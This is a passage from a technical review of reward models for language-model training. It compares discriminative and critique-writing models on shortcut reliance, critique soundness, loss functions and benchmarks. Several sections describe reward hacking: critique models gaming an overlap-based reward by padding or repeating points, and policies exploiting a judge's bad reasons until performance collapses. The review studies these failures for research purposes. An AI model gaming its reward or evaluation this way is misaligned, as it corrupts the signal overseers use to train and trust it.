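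The amount of training data matters for text as well. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained classifiers from scratch on nine text datasets. Among the 12-layer models, the label-first model beat the discriminative one when examples were scarce, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. The label-first model generally beat the label-last one on small datasets and lost to it on large ones. These tests measured ordinary accuracy without a planted shortcut, but they suggest that the better position for the label could also depend on the amount of data.

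### Which reward models the results apply to

A label-token reward model trained only on the verdict is discriminative in the statistical sense, so neither the protection against shortcuts claimed for generative objectives nor the harm reported from them applies to it directly.

| Reward model | What training covers | How it judges | Closest text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-token | The verdict, given the responses | Probability of the verdict | Discriminative |
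| GRAM | The responses without labels, then the verdict | Probability of the verdict | Label last |
| Implicit | The preference, through response probabilities | Log-probability of the response | Label first, but with a discriminative loss |

GRAM's first stage uses no preference labels, so it learns $p(x)$ rather than $p(x \mid y)$. Li and colleagues' results suggest learning $p(x)$ should not reduce reliance on shortcuts, while Kasa and colleagues' results for label-last models are more encouraging. The gains Wang and colleagues report from this stage could reflect less reliance on shortcuts or just more exposure to this kind of text.

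An implicit reward model judges a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, much as a label-first classifier does. A true generative classifier for preferences would use

$$r = \log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt},\text{chosen}) - \log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt},\text{rejected})$$

DPO's implicit reward has the same form, with the reference model in place of the model of rejected responses. But DPO trains it with the Bradley-Terry loss, which a model can lower by changing the probability of a few telling tokens, without accounting for the whole response. The implicit reward therefore uses the read-out that Kasa and colleagues blame for the errors of label-first models, but it lacks the training that Li and colleagues credit for the benefits.

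A true generative classifier would not automatically ignore length either. If chosen responses average 100 tokens and rejected ones 50, the chance of stopping at any given token is about 1% for chosen responses and 2% for rejected ones. Each extra token then adds $\ln(0.99/0.98) \approx 0.01$ to the reward, so a response of 200 tokens gains about 1.5 over one of 50 from length alone. The rest of the text would have to favor the shorter response by more than that for it to score higher.

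Preference data also differ from the data on which LDA did best. In those data, the core feature almost always determined the label, whereas raters often disagree about which response is better. If quality predicts the label only weakly, a generative classifier is less likely to weight it more heavily than length. Noisy labels are a problem for discriminative reward models too. When *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped half the labels in a preference dataset, making them uninformative, the trained model's rewards still correlated with length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

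None of these papers trains a generative classifier on chosen and rejected responses and compares its worst-group accuracy with that of a discriminative reward model, and there may be no published test of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ignavier Ng et al., 2025) is the closest work. It assumes that hidden factors generate each text, some tied to real quality and others to shortcuts such as length or sycophancy. Its method infers the quality factors from the text and trains a reward model on them, and the paper reports that this model relies less on shortcuts. The method models the input to find better features for a reward model, but it does not classify responses by Bayes' rule.

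## Whether writing a critique first teaches better criteria

Proponents of critique-writing reward models argue that a model that has to name what matters for a particular prompt is less likely to rely on a shortcut such as "longer answers win". The arguments about generative classifiers don't explain why it would avoid shortcuts, because a critique-writing model is discriminative in the statistical sense. Whether it learns to name the right things depends on what it is rewarded for during training.

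### Weighing features prompt by prompt

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, put this argument into a formula. (They are a different group from the one that built GRAM.) Suppose the quality of a response is a weighted sum of attributes,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, z_k$$

where $z_k$ measures an attribute such as accuracy or detail and $w_k$ is its importance. The right weights differ from prompt to prompt. A preference label doesn't reveal them, so a discriminative model has to infer them from patterns across the whole dataset.

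In the ocean pair, suppose the two attributes are following the request for two species and giving detail. "Dolphin and shark." scores 1 for following the request and 0.3 for detail, while the longer answer scores 0 and 1. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which might suit most of the dataset, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.51. A model that first writes that the number of species is decisive for this prompt might use weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the short answer would then win by 0.86 to 0.20.

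A linear head can also apply different criteria to different prompts. Its weights are fixed, but the representation they are applied to depends on the prompt, so detail can raise the score for one prompt and have no effect for another. The clearer advantage of a critique is extra computation. A model with a linear head scores a response in one pass through the network, whereas a model that writes a critique can solve a maths problem step by step and then compare the responses with its own solution. Chen and colleagues trained and tested versions of a 14B model with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit.

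### What RM-R1 gains from its critiques

Chen and colleagues trained their reward model, RM-R1, to imitate critiques by stronger language models, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 or −1 that depended only on the verdict. To test whether the critiques help, they also trained the same 32B starting model to output just the verdict. The figures are accuracies in per cent on three public benchmarks.

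| Training | Writes a critique? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all pairs | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitating critiques, then verdicts only | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Imitating critiques, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| Verdicts only, about 9,000 pairs | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Imitating critiques, about 9,000 pairs | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

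Critiques barely change the score on RewardBench but add 5 to 7 points on RMB. The model in the second row trained on the same critiques, then learned to answer without writing one, and it gained nothing on RMB. The benefit therefore seems to come from writing a critique at the time of judging. Most of it appears after imitation, before any reinforcement learning. However, a language model labelled the RMB pairs, so a reward model that has learned to write arguments like those of other language models may have an advantage on that benchmark in particular.

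A second set of experiments separates the parts of the recipe, again at 32B and on RewardBench.

| Version | Easy chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model with a prompt | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With written criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With sorting into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
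| With imitation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, yet it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Asking the model to write down its criteria, the step most relevant to the argument for critiques, adds only 0.6. Imitation mainly restores accuracy on easy chat, which reinforcement learning had reduced, and slightly lowers the score on reasoning. It also makes training more stable. In a 14B model trained without it, the critiques grew longer during training and the reward dropped sharply near the end.

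One of the paper's examples shows how the critiques differ. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and the first response lists eleven without explanation while the second explains seven. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the first because it was comprehensive and clearly organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, objected that "vision loss" and "painful red or yellow skin lesions" are not typical of the disease, and correctly chose the second. Its criteria are better suited to a medical question. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight, so the objection to "vision loss" is doubtful, and the reward for the verdict would still be +1.

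### How a guess earns the full reward

Wang and colleagues object to outcome-only supervision because it reinforces bad critiques when the verdict is right. A model can often reach the right verdict with a bad critique because there are only two possible verdicts.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the first response, but only because the list is easy to scan, so a policy trained on such judgements would learn to write lists.

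A simple model shows how common lucky verdicts can be. Suppose that a share $p$ of critiques is sound and always leads to the right verdict, and that the rest lead to a coin toss. The accuracy is then $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$, and the share of correct verdicts that rest on unsound critiques is

$$\frac{(1-p)/2}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

At $p = 0.6$ the model is right 80% of the time, and 25% of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. At $p = 0.2$ it is right 60% of the time, and two thirds of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. On a maths problem with 1,000 equally plausible answers instead of two, a guess would be right once in 1,000 attempts, so at $p = 0.6$ fewer than 0.1% of the model's correct answers would be lucky guesses.

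GRPO reinforces these lucky verdicts. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of one pair, two sound and six unsound, and three of the unsound ones reach the right verdict, as do both sound ones. Those five critiques get a reward of +1 and the other three get −1, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97. Each of the five, including the three unsound ones, gets an advantage of 0.77.

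Outcome-only supervision still favours sound critiques on average, since they earn +1 every time while guesses average zero. The difference can disappear when unsound critiques follow a shortcut instead of guessing. If raters are inconsistent, sound critiques might match the label 80% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.6. Critiques that always praise the longer response earn the same average if the longer response wins 80% of pairs, so training on the verdicts alone doesn't favour the sound critiques.

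### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

Wang and colleagues measured the problem using pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explained their preferences in writing. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's critique with the human one, and counted the model's critique as flawed if the two had too little in common. The middle column of figures gives their results. The last column is calculated from the other two by assuming that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which Wang and colleagues found was almost always true.

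| Model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | How often a flawed critique reached the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 58% |
| RM-R1 7B | 65.0% | 44.24% | 45% |

The last column is close to 50% for all three models, so the coin toss fairly describes what happens when these critiques go wrong. On competition maths problems, by contrast, the models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

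To compare the model's critique with the human critique, a language model extracts the core points from both, leaving out minor complaints, and calculates an F1 score from their overlap. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's points that match a human point) and recall (the share of the human's points that the model made). If the human made two core points, and the model made three and matched one, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. If the model had matched both, F1 would be 0.8.

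Wang and colleagues validated this method on 49 hand-labelled critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels on 45 of them. Without seeing the human critiques, it agreed on only 36, and the smaller GPT-5-mini on only 24, which is no better than chance. A human reference clearly helps, but with only 49 cases, Gemini's true agreement rate when it has one could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

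The method is also biased towards finding flaws, because two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons, and a model that gives a valid reason the annotator didn't mention gets no credit for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the lowest share of flawed critiques in the table, also judged its own critiques.

### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to make the overlap part of the reward:

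$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda s & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the two sound critiques in the earlier group of eight would get a reward of 2, the three lucky ones 1 and the three wrong ones 0. The advantage of a lucky critique falls from 0.77 to 0.16, while that of a sound one rises to 1.44. Lucky critiques now score only slightly above the group's average, but still well above wrong ones, whose advantage is −1.12.

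Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had one. For the other pairs, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to read a critique and predict the reward it would have received. MetaRM has a regression head that outputs a number, so a model much like a discriminative reward model grades the critiques of a generative one. It needs constant updating because the critiques change during training, and a frozen MetaRM becomes steadily less accurate. Without MetaRM, adding the bonus only where human critiques existed gave worse results than leaving it out, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the conflict between two reward scales.

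The table compares the 7B model with one trained the same way but without the reward for critiques. The other benchmarks cover instruction following, writing and general tasks.

| Benchmark | Verdict only | With critique reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.3 | 73.8 | +2.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4 | 57.6 | +3.2 |
| SCAN-HPD | 67.1 | 68.2 | +1.1 |
| HREF | 66.5 | 69.3 | +2.8 |
| LitBench | 65.4 | 65.8 | +0.4 |
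| WQ-Arena | 53.1 | 54.2 | +1.0 |
| WPB | 53.3 | 55.2 | +2.0 |

The average rises from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8% for the better model, but that figure leaves out WPB, the model's second-lowest score.) All the human critiques came from HelpSteer3, so the gains on other benchmarks suggest that something in the critiques generalizes. But the gains are small, and an 8B discriminative model averaged 68.7% on the same seven benchmarks.

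The effect on policies was larger. Wang and colleagues used each 7B reward model to train a policy for 100 steps, and had four language models compare the two policies' answers to the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The policy trained with the critique reward won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. It led with all four judges, by 5.5 to 23.3 points. In best-of-8 sampling on programming problems, the share solved was 77.1% without any selection, 75.0% when the verdict-only reward model selected the answer, and 86.0% when the reward model trained on critiques did.

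The critiques also became more varied in vocabulary. On the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, they contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, and "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer, which suggests a shift from generic praise to specific faults.

A reward for critiques can be exploited. When Wang and colleagues used recall alone, the model listed as many points as it could, and its benchmark results fell. With F1, long training runs led it to repeat the same point, and its critique reward rose while its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by instructing the language model that computes the similarity to check for repetition. This patches a known shortcut, which is the kind of fix people criticise in discriminative reward models.

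### Requiring the right reason

Lai and colleagues compared two critique-writing judges, Qwen3-14B and the 32B model from *Reward Reasoning Models*. The 32B model learned to reason through reinforcement learning without written examples. (It is unrelated to the data repair called RRM.) The two judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. They then used each judge as the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other policy's performance collapsed.

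They looked for the cause of the collapse in the critiques. They call a verdict spuriously correct if it matches the label but the critique misses the reasons in a reference critique. On HelpSteer3, this was true of 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of the other judge's, with similar gaps on the other two benchmarks. This fits the idea that a policy learns to exploit a judge's bad reasons. But the judges also differ in size and training, and two runs aren't enough to tell which difference caused the collapse.

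The paper's own method, R-Align, gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the critique agrees with the reference, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with a mismatched critique therefore scores the same as a wrong verdict. The table compares Qwen3-14B after ordinary outcome-only training and after R-Align. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the share of correct verdicts that were spurious, both as percentages.

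| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| Outcome-only training | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
| R-Align | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points and made the critiques worse by 7 to 9 points on all three benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence for the objection because it compares the same model before and after training. But in an 8B model, outcome-only training left the share of spurious verdicts almost unchanged, so the effect isn't universal.

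By this measure, R-Align made the critiques much sounder at both sizes, but it improved accuracy far less. Compared with outcome-only training, R-Align gained 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 at 14B. In the other five comparisons, it gained less than 1 point in four and lost slightly in one. However, Lai and colleagues report consistent gains for policies trained with R-Align in science and mathematics, coding, instruction following and general tasks. Together with the results of Wang and colleagues, this suggests that sounder critiques matter more for training a policy than for benchmark accuracy.

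Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques and also judged whether other critiques agreed with them. For two of the benchmarks, it wrote them knowing the correct label but without a human explanation. For HelpSteer3, it summarised reviews from several annotators. Only 1.6% to 5.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's own correct verdicts were counted as spurious, so the measure partly reflects how closely a model's reasoning matches Gemini 3 Pro's. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues estimated that 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts were spurious, less than half of the 26.10% that Wang and colleagues found.

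### Making a few human critiques go further

A yes-or-no reward for the critique doesn't indicate which point the model missed. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep that information, using 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. (This is not the group that tested generative classifiers for shortcuts.)

From the human critiques they train two helper models. One reads a prompt and two responses and lists the key points that a good critique should make. The other checks a critique against the list and marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points in these three groups, the score of the critique is

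$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

and a correct verdict earns $1 + \lambda q$. For the ocean pair, the list might say that the prompt asks for two species, that the longer answer names three, and that the short answer isn't a full sentence. A critique that makes the first two points and omits the third scores $4/5 = 0.8$. If it makes the first, omits the third and claims that the longer answer names two species, it scores $2/5 = 0.4$. An error costs twice as much as an omission.

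The marked list also helps when every critique in a GRPO group reaches the wrong verdict. All of them then get a reward of 0, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Li and colleagues then show the model one of its failed critiques with the marked list, but without the correct label, and ask for a new assessment. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one and the model can learn from the group. The new verdict could still be right by luck, but its critique is scored against the list like any other.

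The model that writes the lists keeps learning during training. Its lists should rank critiques with the right verdict above those with the wrong one and, where a human critique exists, reproduce the finer ranking implied by the points in it. The 48,000 pairs without human critiques have only labels to learn from, so on those pairs the lists could drift towards whatever points happen to accompany correct verdicts. Starting from human critiques, and continuing to train on them, is meant to prevent this drift.

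Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, and report higher accuracy on all seven benchmarks than with outcome-only training or the method of Wang and colleagues. The helpers learned from the human critiques only indirectly, through lists that a larger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, made from them. The helpers are needed only in training, so judging takes no more computation than with any other critique-writing model.

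### Reasoning under the Bradley-Terry loss

All these remedies keep the reward for a correct verdict and add something to it. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) replace that reward with the Bradley-Terry likelihood in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*. With their method, BTPO, researchers can ask how much of a reward model's performance comes from the loss and how much from the reasoning.

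Like the generative verifiers of 2024, their model reads one response at a time, writes a critique and gives a probability of "Yes", and the score is that probability averaged over the critiques it might write. BTPO uses these averages, $p_c$ for the chosen response and $p_r$ for the rejected one, as the strengths in the original Bradley-Terry formula, so the chosen response wins with probability $p_c/(p_c + p_r)$. The loss is the negative log of that probability, and its gradient is

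$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\frac{p_r}{p_c + p_r}\,\big(\nabla\log p_c - \nabla\log p_r\big)$$

The fraction in front is the probability the model gives to the wrong response, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little influence, as in an ordinary discriminative model. Training with a reward for the verdict does not include this factor.

BTPO can't compute the average over all possible critiques, so it estimates it from four per response. Suppose the four critiques of the chosen response lead to "Yes" with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, an average of 0.6, and those of the rejected response average 0.3. The chosen response then wins with probability 0.67, so the update is scaled by 0.33. Each critique gets a share of the update in proportion to its probability of "Yes". For the chosen response the shares are 0.375, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.08, so training reinforces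 the most favourable critique most strongly. For the rejected response, it discourages the most favourable critique most strongly. BTPO doesn't check whether the favourable critique is sound, so the objection to outcome-only supervision applies to it as well.

Feng and colleagues trained separate models on three kinds of preference pair and tested each on held-out pairs of the same kind. The accuracies below are for Llama 3.2 3B.

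| Method | Critique | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | None | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with ready-made critiques | Written by the untrained model | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO with a reward for the verdict | Trained | 63.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| BTPO without the factor in front | Trained | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | Trained | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

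The first two rows have the same loss and differ in whether the model sees a critique. Critiques from an untrained model add less than 1 point. When BTPO also trains the model to write them, the gain over plain Bradley-Terry is 1.3 to 4.4 points. The gain is largest for maths, where working through the solution should help most. In one example, the critique simplifies $\sqrt{242}$ to $11\sqrt{2}$, which shows that a response giving 22 is wrong. All four language models that Feng and colleagues tried show gains, though some individual gains are small enough to be due to chance.

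The choice of loss makes a much bigger difference in this table. When trained with a reward for the verdict, the critique-writing model does far worse than a discriminative model that writes nothing, and it performs at chance on two of the three tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that earlier critique-writing models fail because they neglect the statistics of preferences.

That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison puts the verdict reward at a disadvantage. The models weren't first trained to imitate written critiques, a step Chen and colleagues found important, and Feng and colleagues attribute results below 50% mostly to formatting errors and count them as 50%. Feng and colleagues also tested the finished 7B version of RM-R1, which had been trained to imitate critiques, and it scored only 55.0% on the maths pairs. It did much better elsewhere, so something about this test may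 not suit it. The GRPO model also reads both responses together, while the BTPO model reads them separately, so the loss isn't the only difference between them.

Removing the factor in front is a cleaner test because nothing else changes. Accuracy drops by 11.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by 19.5 on maths. But without that factor, the loss becomes $\log p_r - \log p_c$, which training can lower without limit by driving the rejected response's probability of "Yes" towards zero. The result shows that a reward model needs a loss whose gradient shrinks once a pair is ranked correctly, but not that this loss has to be Bradley-Terry. GRPO has a similar property, because when every verdict in a group is right, the rewards are equal and give no training signal.

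## How well each kind judges new pairs and trains a policy

An out-of-distribution test can differ from the training pairs in more than wording and domain. A reward model also has to stay accurate during reinforcement learning, where the responses it judges keep changing as the policy changes.

### What can be new about a test

The easiest test uses new pairs from the same source as the training data. On this test in the GRAM experiments, the plain discriminative model did slightly better than the label-token one. Tests can also use new raters, which matters because people want different things from an answer and reward models memorise traits of the people in their data. If the responses come from new language models, a reward model can no longer favour a style it learned in training. Tests can also change the domain or the wording. Changes in wording hurt implicit reward models much more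 than discriminative ones.

Responses from a policy in training are a harder test, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one in 1,000 ordinary responses. About 0.2% of test pairs would include such a response, so the flaw could lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But if the policy produces some of these responses during training, it can learn to produce them almost every time.

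### What the public benchmarks test

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that RewardBench, the source of many figures in earlier sections, collects pairs from existing datasets such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Developers may have trained on similar data, which would make these pairs less new to their models than they seem.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts written by people. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), each case outside the ties subset has one chosen response and three rejected ones, written by several language models. The benchmark therefore tests reward models on new prompts, and tests many of them on responses from language models that are new to them.

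Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the chosen response above three rejected ones. A model that ranks it above any single rejected response 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The task also differs between the two kinds of model, since a discriminative model scores the four responses separately, while the generative judges in *Beyond Rubrics* read all four together and pick one.

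RM-Bench, used in the DynaCF experiments to test substance against style, relies on small changes in content. JudgeBench, a benchmark for language-model judges, uses hard questions with checkable answers, so its labels depend on correctness rather than taste. None of these benchmarks contains responses from a policy trained against the reward model under test.

### A competition built from disagreements

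In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most, because a pair on which all the models agree doesn't help to rank them.

They took prompts from six benchmarks and rewrote them into harder variants, so that reward models would be less likely to have trained on them. For each of 1,000 prompts, five language models drawn from a pool of 20 wrote an answer. Ten reward models scored the answers, and each model's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If $s_P$ and $s_Q$ are the rescaled scores of two reward models, their discrepancy on answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

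$$D = \big|\,[s_P(y_1) - s_P(y_2)] - [s_Q(y_1) - s_Q(y_2)]\,\big|$$

Suppose one reward model gives "Dolphin and shark." 0.7 and the longer ocean answer 0.4, while another gives them 0.35 and 0.75. The margins are 0.3 and −0.4, so the discrepancy is 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the two answers, and the reward model that agrees with it wins. Claude does this for the ten answer pairs with the largest discrepancy in each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, making 450 judgements. A Bradley-Terry model then ranks the reward models from their wins. On a sample of 200 answer pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

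The ranking differed a lot from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its contested pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does far better on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%, behind a 2023 model from OpenAssistant. These rates are relative because when two reward models disagree, only one can agree with Claude, so the average over all ten is about 50%. A rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model misjudges three quarters of ordinary pairs.

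The newer models may rank low because they are overfitted to static benchmarks, as Luo and colleagues suggest, but the method could also contribute. The rescaling uses each model's most extreme scores, so a single outlier can shrink all of a model's other margins towards zero. The largest discrepancies then occur where the opposing model is most confident, and so probably right. Claude may also favour detailed answers. In one of the paper's examples, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. The paper counts the Skywork model's preference as a bias.

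All ten reward models are discriminative, so the competition can't show which kind generalises better, only how much a ranking depends on the choice of pairs. Fine-tuning an 8B discriminative model on 4,500 of the contested pairs raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%, but lowered its score on the focus subset by 5.4 points. For comparison, the best critique-writing models in the previous section scored 57.6% at 7B and 92.0% at 14B. The gap between those two scores is so large that the test format may differ as well as the model size.

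### Why leaderboards can't isolate the objective

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the widest collection of scores for both kinds of reward model. The paper's own model, BR-RM, writes its critique in two turns. It first picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. It then rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. Training rewards only the verdict and the correct format.

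The table gives accuracies in per cent for some of the 26 models they compare, with the time per judgement where they measured it.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Discriminative | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Discriminative | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 | – |
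| JudgeLRM 7B | Critique-writing | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 | 64.3 | – |
| RM-R1 32B | Critique-writing | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 10.3 |
| BR-RM 8B | Critique-writing | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 9.5 |
| BR-RM 14B | Critique-writing | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 | 15.9 |

The 70B discriminative model ranks first of the 26 models on RewardBench but fifteenth on RM-Bench. Either benchmark alone would lead to the opposite conclusion from the other about whether discriminative models are the best judges.

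In the DynaCF experiments, a repaired discriminative model with only 4 billion parameters scored 73.1% on RM-Bench, more than the 70B model here. The 70B result therefore isn't the best that discriminative models can do, which casts doubt on Jiao and colleagues' inference that these models have reached a plateau on reasoning. Their inference that written reasoning helps only above 14 billion parameters is also doubtful.

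The evidence on size is mixed too. JudgeLRM 7B trails all four discriminative models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which average between 72.3% and 77.5%. But the 7B version of RM-R1 averages 73.9%, within that range, and BR-RM 8B beats every discriminative model in the comparison. JudgeLRM 7B and BR-RM 8B both write critiques and are almost the same size, yet they differ by 18 points, much more than the gap between the best discriminative model and the best generative one.

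BR-RM's lead on RM-Bench could come from its starting model, training data or test-time computation, since all three vary along with the objective. BR-RM builds on Qwen3, a newer family than the Llama 3.1 models behind two of the discriminative entries. Its training data include pairs on code and step-by-step maths, and RM-Bench has sections on both. The 8B BR-RM also takes 9.5 seconds per judgement, compared with a quarter of a second for the 70B discriminative model.

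Extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy, though. When Jiao and colleagues trained 14B versions with one to four turns, accuracy peaked at two. They suspect that with more turns the model starts to report errors that don't exist.

### Two models from one project

Even two reward models from the same research group can differ in several ways at once. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminative and a critique-writing reward model to judge text, images, video and other media. On their benchmark of 3,725 human-labelled pairs, with ties excluded, the discriminative model scored 73.7% and the critique-writing model 69.7%.

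The first figure averages nine tasks and the second only seven, because the critique-writing model wasn't tested on audio. On the seven shared tasks, the discriminative model's lead grows from 4.0 to 4.8 points. But the two started from different language models, and the discriminative model was trained on all 317,000 pairs in the project's dataset, while the critique-writing model saw 10,000. On the shared tasks, training raised the discriminative model's score from 62.1%, measured by prompting its starting model as a judge, to 74.5%. The critique-writing model rose from 67.4% to 69.7%. Because the discriminative model had about 32 times as much data, these gains are weak evidence about the objectives.

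The audio results are more informative, because the discriminative model's training pairs included no audio. The model still improved from 69.8% to 75.4% at judging answers about sound clips and from 54.8% to 66.4% at judging generated sound. A discriminative model can therefore apply what it has learned to a domain missing from its preference pairs.

### More recent comparisons

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (July 2026) mostly supports the pattern in GRAM. Its discriminative baseline fitted the training distribution better than its generative one, but generalised poorly to the benchmarks RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. The paper's own model, LatentRM, outperformed both baselines on these benchmarks, scoring 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness. It is a hybrid in which a language model writes out its reasoning and a scalar reward model uses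 that reasoning to score the response. The language model is trained to write reasoning that makes the observed preferences more likely under the scalar model. If the result holds up, written reasoning helps on new pairs even when the final judgement is a number, which weakens the case for expressing the verdict itself in words.

Results differ when the preferences are new. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how reward models generalise across people who want different things. The best discriminative model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and scored 69.97% on pairs. The best generative judge, a prompted language model with 235 billion parameters, scored 69.77%. On a separate measure of how consistently they ranked responses, the discriminative model scored 57.95% and the generative judge 16.34%. The same discriminative model had come only seventh of ten in the discrepancy competition.

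Generative models can also get worse outside their training domains. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that a generative model trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of three domains scored 58.1% on ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, slightly below its starting model's 59.4%. The paper's alternative, which trains a specialist for each domain and then combines them into one model, scored 61.0%.

### A better judge that is hardly a better reward

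The 3B comparison in *RRC*, by the group that built GRAM, is the most direct test of whether a reward model that judges answers better also trains a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative and a generative model on the same 40,500 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, and the generative one ranked answers much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then used each model as the reward for training an 8B policy with GRPO and compared the policies' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained with the discriminative model won 30.5% of the time, and the one trained with the generative model won 31.4%. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance.

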